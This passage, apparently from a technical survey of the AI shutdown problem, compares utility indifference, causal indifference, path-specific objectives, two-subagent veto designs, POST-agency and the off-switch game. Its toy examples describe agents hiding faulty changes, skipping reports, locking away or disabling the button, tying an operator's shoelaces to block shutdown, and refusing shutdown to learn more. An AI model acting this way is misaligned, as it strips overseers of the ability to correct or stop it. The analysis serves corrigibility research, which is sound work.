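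The agent prefers disclosing the change to hiding it only because concealment takes effort in this example. If concealment saved effort instead, the agent would conceal. It has no motive to deceive the human, but nothing in its score rewards it for keeping anyone informed either. A report on the change matters only through its effect on the human's decision, which the agent ignores. Suppose the agent could make the change openly but skip the report, saving effort worth 0.2 points, and that the human then has no information to act on and never presses. Skipping is worth 6.2 and disclosing 6, so the agent would skip the report if the small job were unavailable.

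### Planning for worlds in which the button moves by itself

Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* makes the outside setting concrete with a three-sided die. The agent can see the button but not the die, which determines what an invisible mechanism does. The mechanism jams the button with a tiny probability, pushes it down with the same probability, and otherwise does nothing, so that the button moves only if somebody pushes it. The agent's utility is q × U_N in worlds where the mechanism jams the button, (1 − q) × U_S in worlds where it pushes the button, and zero in all other worlds.

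Such an agent plans only for the rare worlds in which no one's attempt to press the button has any effect, so it has no reason to press the button or guard it. Until the button's state is settled, the agent will gather resources and put off important decisions, because it will soon learn which utility function it should maximize. Taylor notes that a q very close to 1 gives a variant of utility indifference.

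The mechanism has to be invisible to the agent. If the agent could tell that a person had moved the button, it would know it was in an ordinary world, where its utility is zero whatever it does, and it would have no reason to shut down. In the discussion of *Stop button*, a related causal design, a critic imagines such a failure. The overseers see the agent preparing to kill everyone and want to stop it. The agent locks the doors to its button and explains that it cares only about wishes produced by an outside intervention, while theirs has an ordinary cause, the agent's own conduct.

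Taylor's first objection to the die construction is that the agent would accept bad bets, because it plans for worlds in which the button is unrelated to what the human wants. Suppose that after disclosure someone offers the agent a ticket that pays 1 if the button is pressed even though the change is sound. The payout counts equally under both utility functions. The human in the example presses the button only when there is a fault, so the ticket is close to worthless. With q at one half, however, the agent values it at 0.25, so anyone with ordinary beliefs could keep selling it such tickets.

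Commenters on Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* found a related loss that occurs without a trader. A fair coin is flipped, the agent makes either a paperclip or a staple, and somebody then presses the button if and only if the coin came up heads. A paperclip scores 2 if the button is pressed, a staple scores 1 if it isn't, and any other outcome scores 0. An agent that saw the coin and used it to predict the press would make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, earning 1.5 on average. The agent that ignores the channel imagines the button as set from outside, independently of the coin, so it always makes paperclips and earns 1 on average.

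One commenter thought this behaviour was correct because the coin matters only through the button. The reply was that people also want a shutdownable agent to start winding down safely if its overseers look worried, without trying to change their minds. Causal indifference does not distinguish responding to the overseers' worry from manipulating them, since both depend on a link between their state of mind and the button.

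The rule in that post, an idea of Chris Olah's that Taylor formalised, does not fix the weights in advance. It takes the probability of a press from the agent's own behaviour, then has the agent choose as if that probability would not move. Taylor illustrates it with four acts:

- The agent can shut down at once, and nobody presses. Given a press, this act would score 10.
- It can press the button itself and then shut down, which scores 5 given a press.
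- It can make ten paperclips, and the human presses.
- It can destroy the button and make nine paperclips.

Without a press, the score is the number of paperclips. With one, making paperclips scores 0. If p is the probability of a press, shutting down at once looks worth 10p and making ten paperclips looks worth 10(1 − p). If the agent is sure to shut down, p = 0 and making paperclips looks better. If it is sure to make paperclips, p = 1 and shutting down looks better. The rule therefore settles only on a mixture of the two acts, each with probability 1/2. Both then look worth 5, more than destroying the button (4.5) or pressing it (2.5).

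The agent actually gets 0 every time, because nobody has pressed the button when it shuts down and somebody always presses it when it makes paperclips. It assigns the right overall probability to a press but ignores the connection between the press and its own action.

### Choosing the conduct the human reacts to

Carey and Everitt describe causal indifference as a special case of a path-specific objective, a score that counts an act's effects along some causal paths and ignores the rest. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt develop the general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They intend it for "delicate" parts of the world, where it is hard to write a reward and deliberate pressure easily does harm. Political beliefs are one of their examples, and a person's decision to press a shutdown button presumably qualifies too.

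The designer picks a default act, ā. The agent then scores any other act a as if the delicate part, Z, took the value it would have had under the default:

score(a) = E[U(a, Z(ā))].

In one demonstration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can barge them into the river. An ordinary agent does this and collects 10. If the person's position is treated as the delicate part of the state, the agent plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so the short path looks useless and it takes the long one. If the agent makes a random move one time in ten and knocks the person in by accident, it then takes the short path. It therefore responds to changes in the delicate part but never tries to cause them.

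Applied to the disclosure example, with the press as the delicate part, the result depends on the default.

| Default act | Disclose | Hide | Small job | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | 4 | 3.5 | 3.25 | Disclose |
| Hide | 6 | 5 | 6.5 | Small job |
| Small job | 3 | 2.5 | 3.25 | Small job |

By making disclosure the default, the designer in effect tells the agent to plan for a well-informed human. The agent assumes that the human will press exactly when the change is faulty, whatever the agent does, so hiding gains nothing and wastes effort. This is a better reason to disclose than the utility-indifferent agent had, because the agent no longer treats a stopped fault as if it scored 8. But it still won't inform the human itself. Skipping the report would be worth 4.1, because the agent assumes that the human has read it anyway.

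The method also requires knowing how people would have behaved under the default. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single time step, experiments cannot in general reveal these path-specific effects. Designers have to simulate them or add assumptions.

Removing an agent's incentive to cause an effect makes it safe only if the agent's unintended side effects are harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They tested removing the incentive in a simulated recommender system whose users grow fonder of whatever it shows them. Three versions of the objective slowed the drift in users' tastes without meaningful loss of accuracy, but tastes drifted even when the system recommended articles at random. A supervisor's attention could be similarly unstable. Months of fluent and mostly accurate reports may lull a person into pressing the button less often, even though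 the agent isn't rewarded for this.

### What people do after the button fails

Taylor's second objection is that if someone pushes the button but it jams and stays up, they will try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs. Their attempts lower U_N in these jammed worlds, so the agent has a reason to prevent them, for instance by manipulating people psychologically.

In the disclosure example, the agent's choice depends on the probability s that a human whose press fails stops it in some other way, which is also worth 0 to it. With the button held up, disclosure is worth 6 − 2s and the small job 6.5 − 3.25s. Hiding is still worth 5, because the human never tries to press. The agent takes the small job if s is below 0.4, discloses if s is between 0.4 and 0.5, and hides if s is above 0.5. At s = 1, when the human always finds another way, disclosure is worth 4, hiding 5 and the small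 job 3.25. These are the same values as for the ordinary maximiser, so causal indifference has no effect on this agent in that case.

Taylor considers telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but calls this brittle and unrealistic. It would also defeat the purpose, since people would be promising not to stop an agent they had just tried to stop.

A designer could set the human's decision rather than the button, as Carey and Everitt do. The agent then imagines a human who has seen a fault and lets the agent run for no reason, rather than one who pushes a jammed button. Their model gives this person no later chance to reconsider, though a real person would probably have several. Setting the button to pressed when nobody wanted to press it also leaves out what people would do next. They would probably restart the agent, and an agent that U_S rewards for staying off might have a reason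 to stop them.

*Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* describes these strange worlds in similar terms. People whose attempt to change the agent has failed will try again, try to shut it down, or panic because something wildly improbable has happened. It would be better if the agent were indifferent between worlds where people choose one utility function for it and worlds where they choose another, because people who get what they chose behave normally. But an agent that compares worlds by what people chose can arrange for their choices to coincide with good luck, which is again news management. A designer seems to have to choose between an agent that manages the news and one that plans for people who behave oddly.

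### Two subagents with a veto

Causal indifference requires a number, q, that sets the trade-off between task utility and shutdown utility. Wentworth and Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024) replaces this number with a negotiation between two expected-utility maximisers inside the agent. One pursues U_N and acts as though the button will certainly stay up, while the other pursues U_S and acts as though it will certainly go down. Each can veto any act, and if either does, the whole agent takes a default act.

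Wentworth and Lorell argue for three results. First, the subagents will bet all their influence on whether the button is pressed, each agreeing to obey the other if it is wrong, so the one that was right controls the second act. Second, the first act must score at least as well as the default on both utility functions, which should rule out building a helper that ignores shutdown. Third, the agent won't manipulate the button, because neither subagent thinks anything can affect it. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident of this last result, since outside parties with ordinary beliefs might offer the agent bets that give it a reason to care whether the button is pressed.

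A commenter proposed a lottery as a counterexample to the third claim. Three cases are equally likely: somebody presses the button, nobody does, or the agent wins control of it. The first two score 0 for both subagents. The third scores 6 for the task subagent (by U_N) and −6 for the shutdown subagent (by U_S). The task subagent averages over the cases without a press, and the shutdown subagent averages over the cases with one. If the agent plans to leave the button up after winning, they expect 3 and 0 respectively. If it plans to press the button, they expect 0 and −3. Both therefore favour leaving the button up, so they appear to agree to manipulation.

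Wentworth answered that these averages condition on the button's state when they should treat it as set from outside. With the button set that way, the task subagent expects 2 and the shutdown subagent expects −2 under either plan, so both are indifferent between the plans. The answer is sound, but it shows that much of the design depends on the subagents never confusing conditional and interventional probabilities.

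Other objections were harder to answer. The two subagents are certain of opposite things, and either belief may well be false. Wentworth suggested adding a third subagent with ordinary beliefs to trade on the internal market and correct its odds, but did not know whether this would bring back a motive to influence the button. Another commenter described an investment that loses 1 point now and gains 10 at every later step. The shutdown subagent expects no later steps, so it might veto the investment. Wentworth replied that U_S need not count those points. That is true, but the answer then depends on a utility function that nobody has written. If the default action is to do nothing and U_S scores that highest, the shutdown subagent will veto everything else.

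Each subagent wants an accurate reading of the button because it expects the reading to be in its favour, but neither wants to keep the button within human reach. One commenter concluded that both would be happy with the button in a vault full of sensors with no people nearby. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their agent would not particularly care if its actions killed the operators as a side effect.

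In a toy model described on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, an agent assumes that a shutdown signal will come whatever it does. The agent starts in a yard, and a human operator is in a lounge. The agent earns 3 points for each thing it makes in a forbidden room and 1 point for each thing it makes elsewhere, but loses 1,000 points if it ignores the signal. If it enters the forbidden room, the operator walks to a control room and sends the signal. The agent can prevent this by first going to the lounge and tying the operator's shoelaces together.

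The agent ties the operator's laces together, then works in the forbidden room for the rest of the run. In an example with invented timings, a run lasts ten steps. Going straight to the forbidden room takes one step and leaves perhaps two productive ones before the signal, for 6 points. Staying in the yard earns at most 10. Going to the lounge, tying the laces and walking on to the forbidden room takes three steps and leaves seven productive ones, for 21. The agent takes it as given that the signal will arrive, but not when, because the timing still depends on how fast the operator can walk.

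Wentworth and Lorell's extension to longer runs addresses this case with one subagent for each moment when the first press could come, and one for no press. Each treats its own moment as set from outside, so none of them would gain time from tied shoelaces. However, more subagents mean more vetoes. If 100 subagents each independently vetoed an act 5 per cent of the time, fewer than 1 act in 100 would pass. One commenter raised this problem for more general versions of the design, and another replied that subagents with neighbouring times want nearly the same things, so their vetoes would mostly coincide.

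### Preferences between runs of equal length

Thornley argues that it is worth finding other routes to shutdownable agents, because creating agents that always do what people want has proved difficult. He proposes POST-agency, which stands for preferences only between same-length trajectories. A trajectory is a complete run, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent may prefer a long run with six paperclips to an equally long run with five, but it has no preference between either of them and any shorter run.

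Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. An agent that is indifferent between a short run and a long run with five paperclips would prefer the long run if that run had six. An agent that satisfies POST would still have no preference, so slightly improving runs of one length gives it no reason to seek that length.

Real acts can lead to trajectories of different lengths, and POST alone does not rank such acts. Neutrality adds that the agent will not give anything up merely to make some lengths more likely than others. A stronger condition, Neutrality+, has the agent maximise expected utility while ignoring how probable each length is. In effect, the agent calculates an act's expected utility given each length, then adds the results using weights that do not depend on those probabilities.

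These definitions use conditional values. They describe an act by the trajectories it may lead to and the probability of each, without recording what caused a run to be short. They include no separate button that could be set from outside, so "given a long run" can only mean "among the runs that turn out long".

In the disclosure example, a run is short if the human presses and long otherwise. Hiding would produce no short runs to average over, so the calculation assumes a tiny chance of an accidental press after every act. On average, long runs are then worth 8 if the agent discloses, about 5 if it hides and 6.5 if it takes the small job. Short runs are worth 0 whatever it does. The agent discloses because the human has removed the faulty changes from the long runs, which is the same poor reason the utility-indifferent agent has. With the same tiny chance of an accident, it would also build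 the arm in the coin example. The table compares the four designs on these cases.

| Design | No-press case | Builds the arm | Has a reason to prepare for shutdown | Disclosure example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Observed | Yes | No | Disclose |
| Causal indifference | Set from outside | No | Yes | Small job |
| Two subagents | Set from outside | No | Yes | Small job |
| POST with Neutrality+ | Observed | Yes | Yes | Disclose |

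*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* raises the concern that an agent with incomplete preferences may refuse any overall shift between two classes of outcome and still improve its results within one class by manipulating the shutdown button. Neutrality rules out giving anything up to change how often people press the button, but the agent can change which events make them press and leave that frequency unchanged.

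Thornley and several co-authors trained small agents towards these conditions with a reward called DReST, short for discounted reward for same-length trajectories. The agent plays a series of short episodes, and its reward for a given length shrinks the more often it has chosen that length in the series. It therefore does best by varying the length at random and performing well at each length. The researchers measured neutrality by how evenly the agent spread its choices over the lengths, and the agents came close to the best possible results in simple gridworlds. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for turning recorded agent runs into shutdown tests, cites a follow-up by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others that applies the approach to language models.

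In the gridworlds, the agent controls how long the run lasts by pressing or ignoring a button that delays shutdown, and no human reacts to what it does. The results are evidence that training can produce an even spread over run lengths, but they cannot show whether the agent would exploit a person whose presses carry information. Thorstad instead objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high safety tax, a loss of performance accepted for the sake of safety.

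Part of that loss could come from ignoring probabilities. Suppose people stop the agent early in one run out of 1,000, and a precaution loses 1 point if the run is long and gains 3 if it is short. An agent that gives both lengths equal weight takes the precaution, although doing so loses almost a full point on average. The larger the stakes in a very unlikely length, the more that length determines what the agent does. Causal indifference with q at one half has the same fault.

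A designer can reduce the loss by choosing weights in advance that roughly match how often people are likely to press. But that frequency depends on the agent's behaviour, which depends on the weights. Letting the weights change with the agent's behaviour brings back the problem in Taylor's four-act game, where the agent had the frequency of presses exactly right and still scored nothing.

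## The off-switch game: the human's reply as evidence about what is wanted

The agents in the previous sections know their own utility functions, and their designers try to keep a press from mattering to them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors set out a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game*. Their agent tries to maximise the human's utility function without knowing what it is, so a press gives it useful evidence about that function. The game is a small case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one utility function but only the person knows what it is.

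### Acting, switching off or waiting

The agent is considering an act that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the act and wait. If it waits, the human either presses the button or lets the act go ahead. Both players receive the same payoff:

| Agent's choice | Human presses | Human does not press |
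|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets an act of value U go ahead, so the response rule is 1 − π(U). Acting is worth E[U] to the agent, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth E[π(U) × U].

A rational human lets the act go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. (Such a human is vigilant, and also never presses without good reason.) Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so the same is true on average:

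E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is therefore never worse than the better of the other two options. It is strictly better if the agent gives some probability to the act being good and some to its being bad. Its advantage over acting is the expected harm that the human prevents, and its advantage over switching off is the expected benefit of the acts that the human approves.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice, and its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking it without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the value instead lies between −10 and 90, Rob is 90 per cent sure she would like the hotel.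 Booking is then worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob should still ask, but the advantage is only half a point.

To fit the disclosure example to this game, we also need the value of a faulty change to the human. Suppose it is −4, where the task utility wrongly awarded 4. Disclosing is then worth 4, because the human stops every faulty change, and hiding is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−5) = 1. The agent therefore discloses, because a faulty change scores 0 if the human stops it and −4 if it runs.

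The small job differs because the presses that halve its value of 6.5 are unrelated to the job. If the agent could do the small job out of the human's reach, it would prefer that to every other option on the list. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generalize this by replacing the human with a chance event, such as a lightning strike, that stops the agent with a fixed probability. Waiting for the lightning is never better than choosing the better of acting and switching off. The agent in this game defers to a press only to the extent that the press carries information about U.

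### A fixed rule applied to the human's own utility

The response rule in this game depends on U. The human is more likely to press the button when the act is harmful than when it is good, and cannot press it if the agent bypasses it, so action-independence fails. The agent waits because it expects the human's choice to reflect U, so as-if independence fails too.

Policy-independence holds because the human's response function π depends only on U, not on the agent's beliefs, its goal or the policy that led it to ask. The agent decides whether to ask the human, but it cannot change how the human answers.

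This assumption is harmless if the human is rational and knows U exactly, because someone who already knows what an act is worth gains nothing from knowing what kind of agent proposed it. The assumption matters more when people make mistakes or see only part of what the agent does, because the agent's motives and how it presents a proposal may then affect the human's reply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the case where the human is unsure of the agent's plans to future work.

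The game also holds the human's utility fixed. Neth notes that Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants, and that Rob might have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy, but sets the matter aside. This is a serious omission. If Rob could talk Alice into liking expensive hotels before asking her about one, he would still do best to ask, and she would sincerely approve, but her approval would no longer protect the preferences she started with.

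### A human who makes mistakes

*The Off-Switch Game* also covers a human who sometimes gives the wrong answer, mostly when little is at stake. This "noisily rational" human follows the rule

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

The parameter β measures how unreliable the human is. As β approaches 0 the human becomes rational, and as it grows the human's answers approach coin flips. Suppose the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting then beats the agent's next best option by

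Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction).

A correction is a human response that overrules the agent's best guess, such as pressing the off switch when μ is positive. The second term is what the agent would lose if corrections were random. The first term offsets that loss and contains the agent's uncertainty multiplied by the slope π′, which measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the value of the act. The agent does better by waiting when the first term is larger.

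For this particular human, the condition simplifies to

β < σ² / (2|μ|).

To see why, compare an act worth u with one worth −u. If U is one of the two, the odds that the agent has guessed the sign correctly are e^(2|μ|u/σ²), and the odds that the human answers correctly are e^(u/β). The agent should wait if the human's odds are better, and u cancels when the two are compared. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, the agent waits for any human with β below 20. If the agent is more confident, with a standard deviation of 10, β has to be below 5. A human with β equal to 5 lets an act worth −5 go ahead about 27 per cent of the time.

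An agent that is certain about what the human wants defers only if the human is perfectly rational. People would sometimes want an agent not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives a similar result for a human who communicates preferences to an agent that estimates utilities by machine learning. If the human is fully rational, the agent never disables the switch. If the human is only boundedly rational, the agent can defer only if it is uncertain.

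Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing which act to propose, and this loss grew with the number of acts available.

### Mistakes as the choices of a player who wants the opposite

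The formula for Δ assumes a normal distribution and a particular pattern of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removes both assumptions by replacing the noisy human with a rational player whose utility function is random. This player's utility function is the human's, u, with some probability and −u otherwise. Because the human has only two possible answers, a mistake always means choosing the worse one, as a player maximising −u would. Nature draws the value of the act and then the player's type, and the agent observes neither.

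The player's choice depends only on the sign of U, so four cases remain: a good or a bad act, put to a player who answers well or badly. To find its best option, the agent needs five numbers:

- P, the probability that the act is good
- G, the average value of a good act
- L, the average harm of a bad act, written as a positive number
- r⁺, the probability that the human approves a good act
- r⁻, the probability that the human stops a bad act

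Acting is worth P × G − (1 − P) × L. Waiting is worth P × r⁺ × G − (1 − P) × (1 − r⁻) × L. Waiting is therefore better than acting when

(1 − P) × r⁻ × L > P × (1 − r⁺) × G,

which means that the human prevents more expected harm than the expected benefit they block.

In the disclosure example, P is 0.5, G is 8 and L is 4. If we ignore the effort of evading the human, the agent waits when r⁻ is more than twice 1 − r⁺. If the supervisor catches every fault, the agent waits as long as the supervisor wrongly stops less than half of the sound changes. If the supervisor catches only 60 per cent of faults, that limit falls to 30 per cent. The logistic rule couldn't treat missed faults and wrongly stopped changes separately.

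Even when a rational player replaces the human, the response rule does not depend on the agent's policy. Wängberg and colleagues let the chance of a mistake depend on whether the act is good or bad, but Nature draws the player's type before the agent moves. The agent therefore cannot make the human more careful by explaining itself well, or more careless by sending too many requests.

### Obedience to someone whose orders reveal their goals

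In the original game, the agent receives one reply from the human. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead studies a robot that receives a long series of orders from a person who sometimes gives the wrong one. The robot knows which features of an outcome might matter to the person, but not how much each one matters, so it estimates these weights from the orders. It can then follow each order or do what it thinks the person would prefer.

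Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model, acting on its average estimate of the weights, never does worse in expectation than one that follows every order. The two behave the same only if the human is rational. With an imperfect human, the robot obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are actually best. When the human is less rational, the robot can eventually gain more over one that always obeys, but it learns more slowly.

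This argument supports disobedience only when the robot's model is right. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot whose model left out features that mattered to the human was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than a robot that always followed orders. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features was more obedient, and still did better than one that always followed orders. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models with too many features rather than too few.

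They also found that a robot using a maximum-likelihood estimate, which picks the weights that make the observed orders most probable, took the same actions even if it was wrong about how noisy the human was. The theoretically optimal method did not have this protection. The maximum-likelihood robot also almost always follows a person's first order, provided some set of weights would make that order best. Milli and colleagues use this to check the robot's model. The robot obeys every order for an initial period while it works out how often it would have followed a first order if it had acted on its model. If it would often have disobeyed, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

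"Should Robots be Obedient?" argues that robots should sometimes disobey. A self-driving car, for example, should let its owner take over in the snow but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. The long-term goal is robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders, and until then the paper favours robots that err towards obedience.

In this model, the person's orders depend only on the current situation and their own goals, so someone whom the robot has disobeyed ten times gives the eleventh order exactly as before. Real owners would probably repeat themselves, exaggerate or stop using the robot. Any of these would change what an order reveals about what the owner wants, and the robot's estimates would be wrong if it kept interpreting orders in the same way.

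### An agent that has nothing left to learn

If an agent defers because it is uncertain, it may stop deferring once it has learned enough. The condition β < σ²/(2|μ|) becomes harder to meet as σ² shrinks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify a related limitation of their model, in which the human's answer is the only source of information about U. With another source, an agent might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

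Suppose, in the first version of the hotel example, Rob can book without Alice's permission and can first read a diary that reveals exactly how much she would like the hotel. Reading the diary and booking only when she would like it is worth 18, the same as asking a rational Alice. If Alice gives the wrong answer one time in ten, asking is worth 15.4, so Rob does better with the diary.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts a dispute over this problem between Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its example, an AI thinks that people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI concludes that people don't want blue paperclips, which leaves two theories. If it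 acts on one of them, it has an even chance of being right, so it expects half of the available value. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue what they really want, so the AI prefers shutdown if it expects them to achieve more than half of that value. With a million theories left, it would prefer shutdown even if it expected people to achieve only a tiny fraction of the value.

Yudkowsky objects that the AI can do better by refusing to shut down, finding out which theory is right, and then acting on it. This gets nearly all the value, so the AI prefers it to shutdown however many theories it started with. This is dangerous if the AI's theories are all wrong. An AI that believes people want paperclips of some colour will ask for their favourite colour and then make paperclips in it, because nothing it can learn will lead it to give up on paperclips.

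Russell replied that teaching a machine to find out what people want is progress, much as writing a correct square-root algorithm is progress over guessing the root of one very large number. He also maintained that the AI would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original game. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences could be far simpler than the preferences themselves, but thought this did not help with shutdown. He argued that if the rule leads to the wrong goal, the AI will pursue it, and that even if the rule is perfect, the AI will do what people want but still won't let them switch it off.

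The disagreement depends largely on whether the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers. If it is, an agent that has learned everything will overrule people only when they are mistaken, which is hard to object to unless people have a right to make their own mistakes. Such an agent may also have good reason to defer for a long time, because knowing someone's values completely does not mean knowing every fact that person knows. In the disclosure example, an agent that knew exactly how bad a fault would be would still gain from asking a human who could tell whether there was one. If the agent has ruled out the truth from the start, more evidence makes it more confident in the wrong goal, and it stops deferring when people most need it to.

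### A sign error in the reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of how an agent's beliefs might leave out the truth. The human is still almost perfectly rational, giving a random order less than 1 per cent of the time, but Carey changes the assumption that the agent can interpret the orders correctly.

The agent can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky path is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error, and the agent scores the risky path as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. An agent with this error can learn the true value of θ from the human's orders, but it prefers the risky path whatever θ is.

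In 5 per cent of cases, the error coincides with θ = 1. The resulting loss of 50 lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human expects to lose overall whatever orders they give. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty agent ignores that too.

Carey then hard-codes the agent to obey the shutdown command. The human can now order the safe path and give the shutdown command if the agent takes the risky one. This strategy is worth 1 when the agent works properly and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But if there is a way around the place where the button works, the faulty agent takes it. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correct agent stop before doing anything useful. Carey also tries a simple form of utility indifference, which works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the agent's reward but fails if avoiding it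 slightly increases the reward.

The check proposed by Milli and colleagues can miss an error of this kind. Carey imagines an agent that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. During the initial period, it sees the human choose this action every time and predicts the choice perfectly. It then takes over and performs the bad version every time. If the good version was shutting down, the agent will ignore shutdown commands permanently.

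A defender of the off-switch game can point out that any safety method fails if somebody programs it wrongly, and that a designer can give the agent a wider range of hypotheses about what people want. Carey answers that a shutdown button is meant for cases where other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on the whole prior and reward function being correct. He would rather combine a small module that programmers can verify, and that overrides everything else, with a value-learning agent that has a slight incentive to keep the module. He thinks such a system could be described within the CIRL framework. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes a step in that direction with an assistance game in which the human sends a shutdown command alongside their preferences. The command works as an emergency stop, and its utility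 does not depend on the task.

### Several rounds and costly questions

In the original game, the human answers one question, loses nothing by answering, and can only approve the act or switch the agent off. Researchers have since extended the game to many rounds, which changes what pressing the off switch means. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and the human presses the switch in the first round because the proposed act is bad. The agent also has an untested second act, worth 1 or −1 per round with equal probability. If the agent shuts down, it gets 0. If it stays on but does nothing that round, it can propose the second act in the next round, and with a rational human it expects 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. The agent has learned from the press that the first act is bad, but it has no reason to shut down.

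A third answer, "don't do that, but stay on", solves this problem. A rational human would use it whenever the agent might still do something useful, so a command to shut down would mean that nothing else was worth trying. But the human would then have to judge the agent's whole future, not just one act. People make more mistakes about long plans than short ones, and the more mistakes the human makes, the less reason the agent has to defer.

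If the agent instead asks about one small step at a time, people can answer accurately but have to answer constantly. An agent that takes their time into account asks only when the expected gain outweighs the interruption. In the first hotel example, Rob gains 8 points by asking. In the second, he gains only half a point, so he should book the hotel without asking if interrupting Alice is worse for her than losing half a point.

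Whether this is a failure is debatable. Few people would want a household robot that asked permission before rinsing each plate. In the example with ten rounds, the agent that refuses to shut down still refrains from the rejected act, and waits and proposes something else. Agents that are not strictly obedient in these ways may still avoid the worst outcomes. That defence depends on the agent being right about which acts are minor, and it is weak if the human gave the shutdown command because they no longer trusted the agent's judgement at all.

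### Answers that do not match preferences

Neth gives two reasons why an agent that is uncertain about people's preferences might still not defer to them. The first is that the agent may reasonably refuse free information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse, provided the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update by conditioning on what it learns. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case, or that have no precise probabilities, can reasonably refuse free information. So can an agent that is unsure whether it will update correctly, and Neth thinks advanced agents will be unsure, since exact updating is computationally intractable and any physical system can malfunction. Designers could avoid building agents that are sensitive to risk or ambiguity, but Neth considers this a significant drawback, because many people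 are sensitive to both and may want their agents to be.

The second reason concerns the human. Alice's answer may not match her preference, because Rob misheard her, because she is deceiving herself or because she is lying. Suppose this happens with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. In the second version of the example, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

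and booking outright is worth 40. Rob therefore books without asking if ε is more than about 1.2 per cent. However small ε is, the same thing happens if Rob is confident enough that Alice will like the hotel.

Good's theorem guarantees that Rob will listen to Alice's answer when it is free, but not that he will follow it. With ε at 2 per cent, he would book the hotel whatever she said, so hearing her answer would change nothing. Hearing it and then deciding for himself is worth 40, while committing to follow it is worth slightly less.

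One reply is that Rob is right not to defer if Alice's answers are unreliable. Neth accepts this when Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and now they would have to specify correct initial beliefs about those preferences, which is probably just as hard. In an example Neth borrows from Russell, Rob is confident in a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, and carries it out without asking.

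Another reply is that such failures may be rare. Neth answers that a single irreversible failure could be catastrophic, and that misleading statements about preferences are too common to assume the risk is tiny. This is a reasonable challenge to a claim of provable safety, but it does not show how often an agent with well-calibrated beliefs would go wrong. That depends on how reliable people are when the stakes are high.

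Neth also mentions that people may mislead an agent for strategic reasons, which a constant error rate ε represents poorly. If Alice knows that Rob abandons a plan only when he is nearly certain that she objects, she has a reason to exaggerate her objections. Once Rob realises this, he has a reason to discount them. The error rate then depends on Rob's policy and on Alice's beliefs about it, so policy-independence fails and Rob can't measure ε once and treat it as a fact about her.

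## When the human sees only part of what the agent does

When the human's response rule depends on the agent's policy, a model has to solve for both at once. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) does this for a human and an agent who want exactly the same thing but see different parts of the situation. In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the agent knows. That assumption is least plausible for the agents people worry about most, since an agent that is hard to shut down probably also has more sensors and computes faster than its supervisor.

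### A pair of policies chosen together

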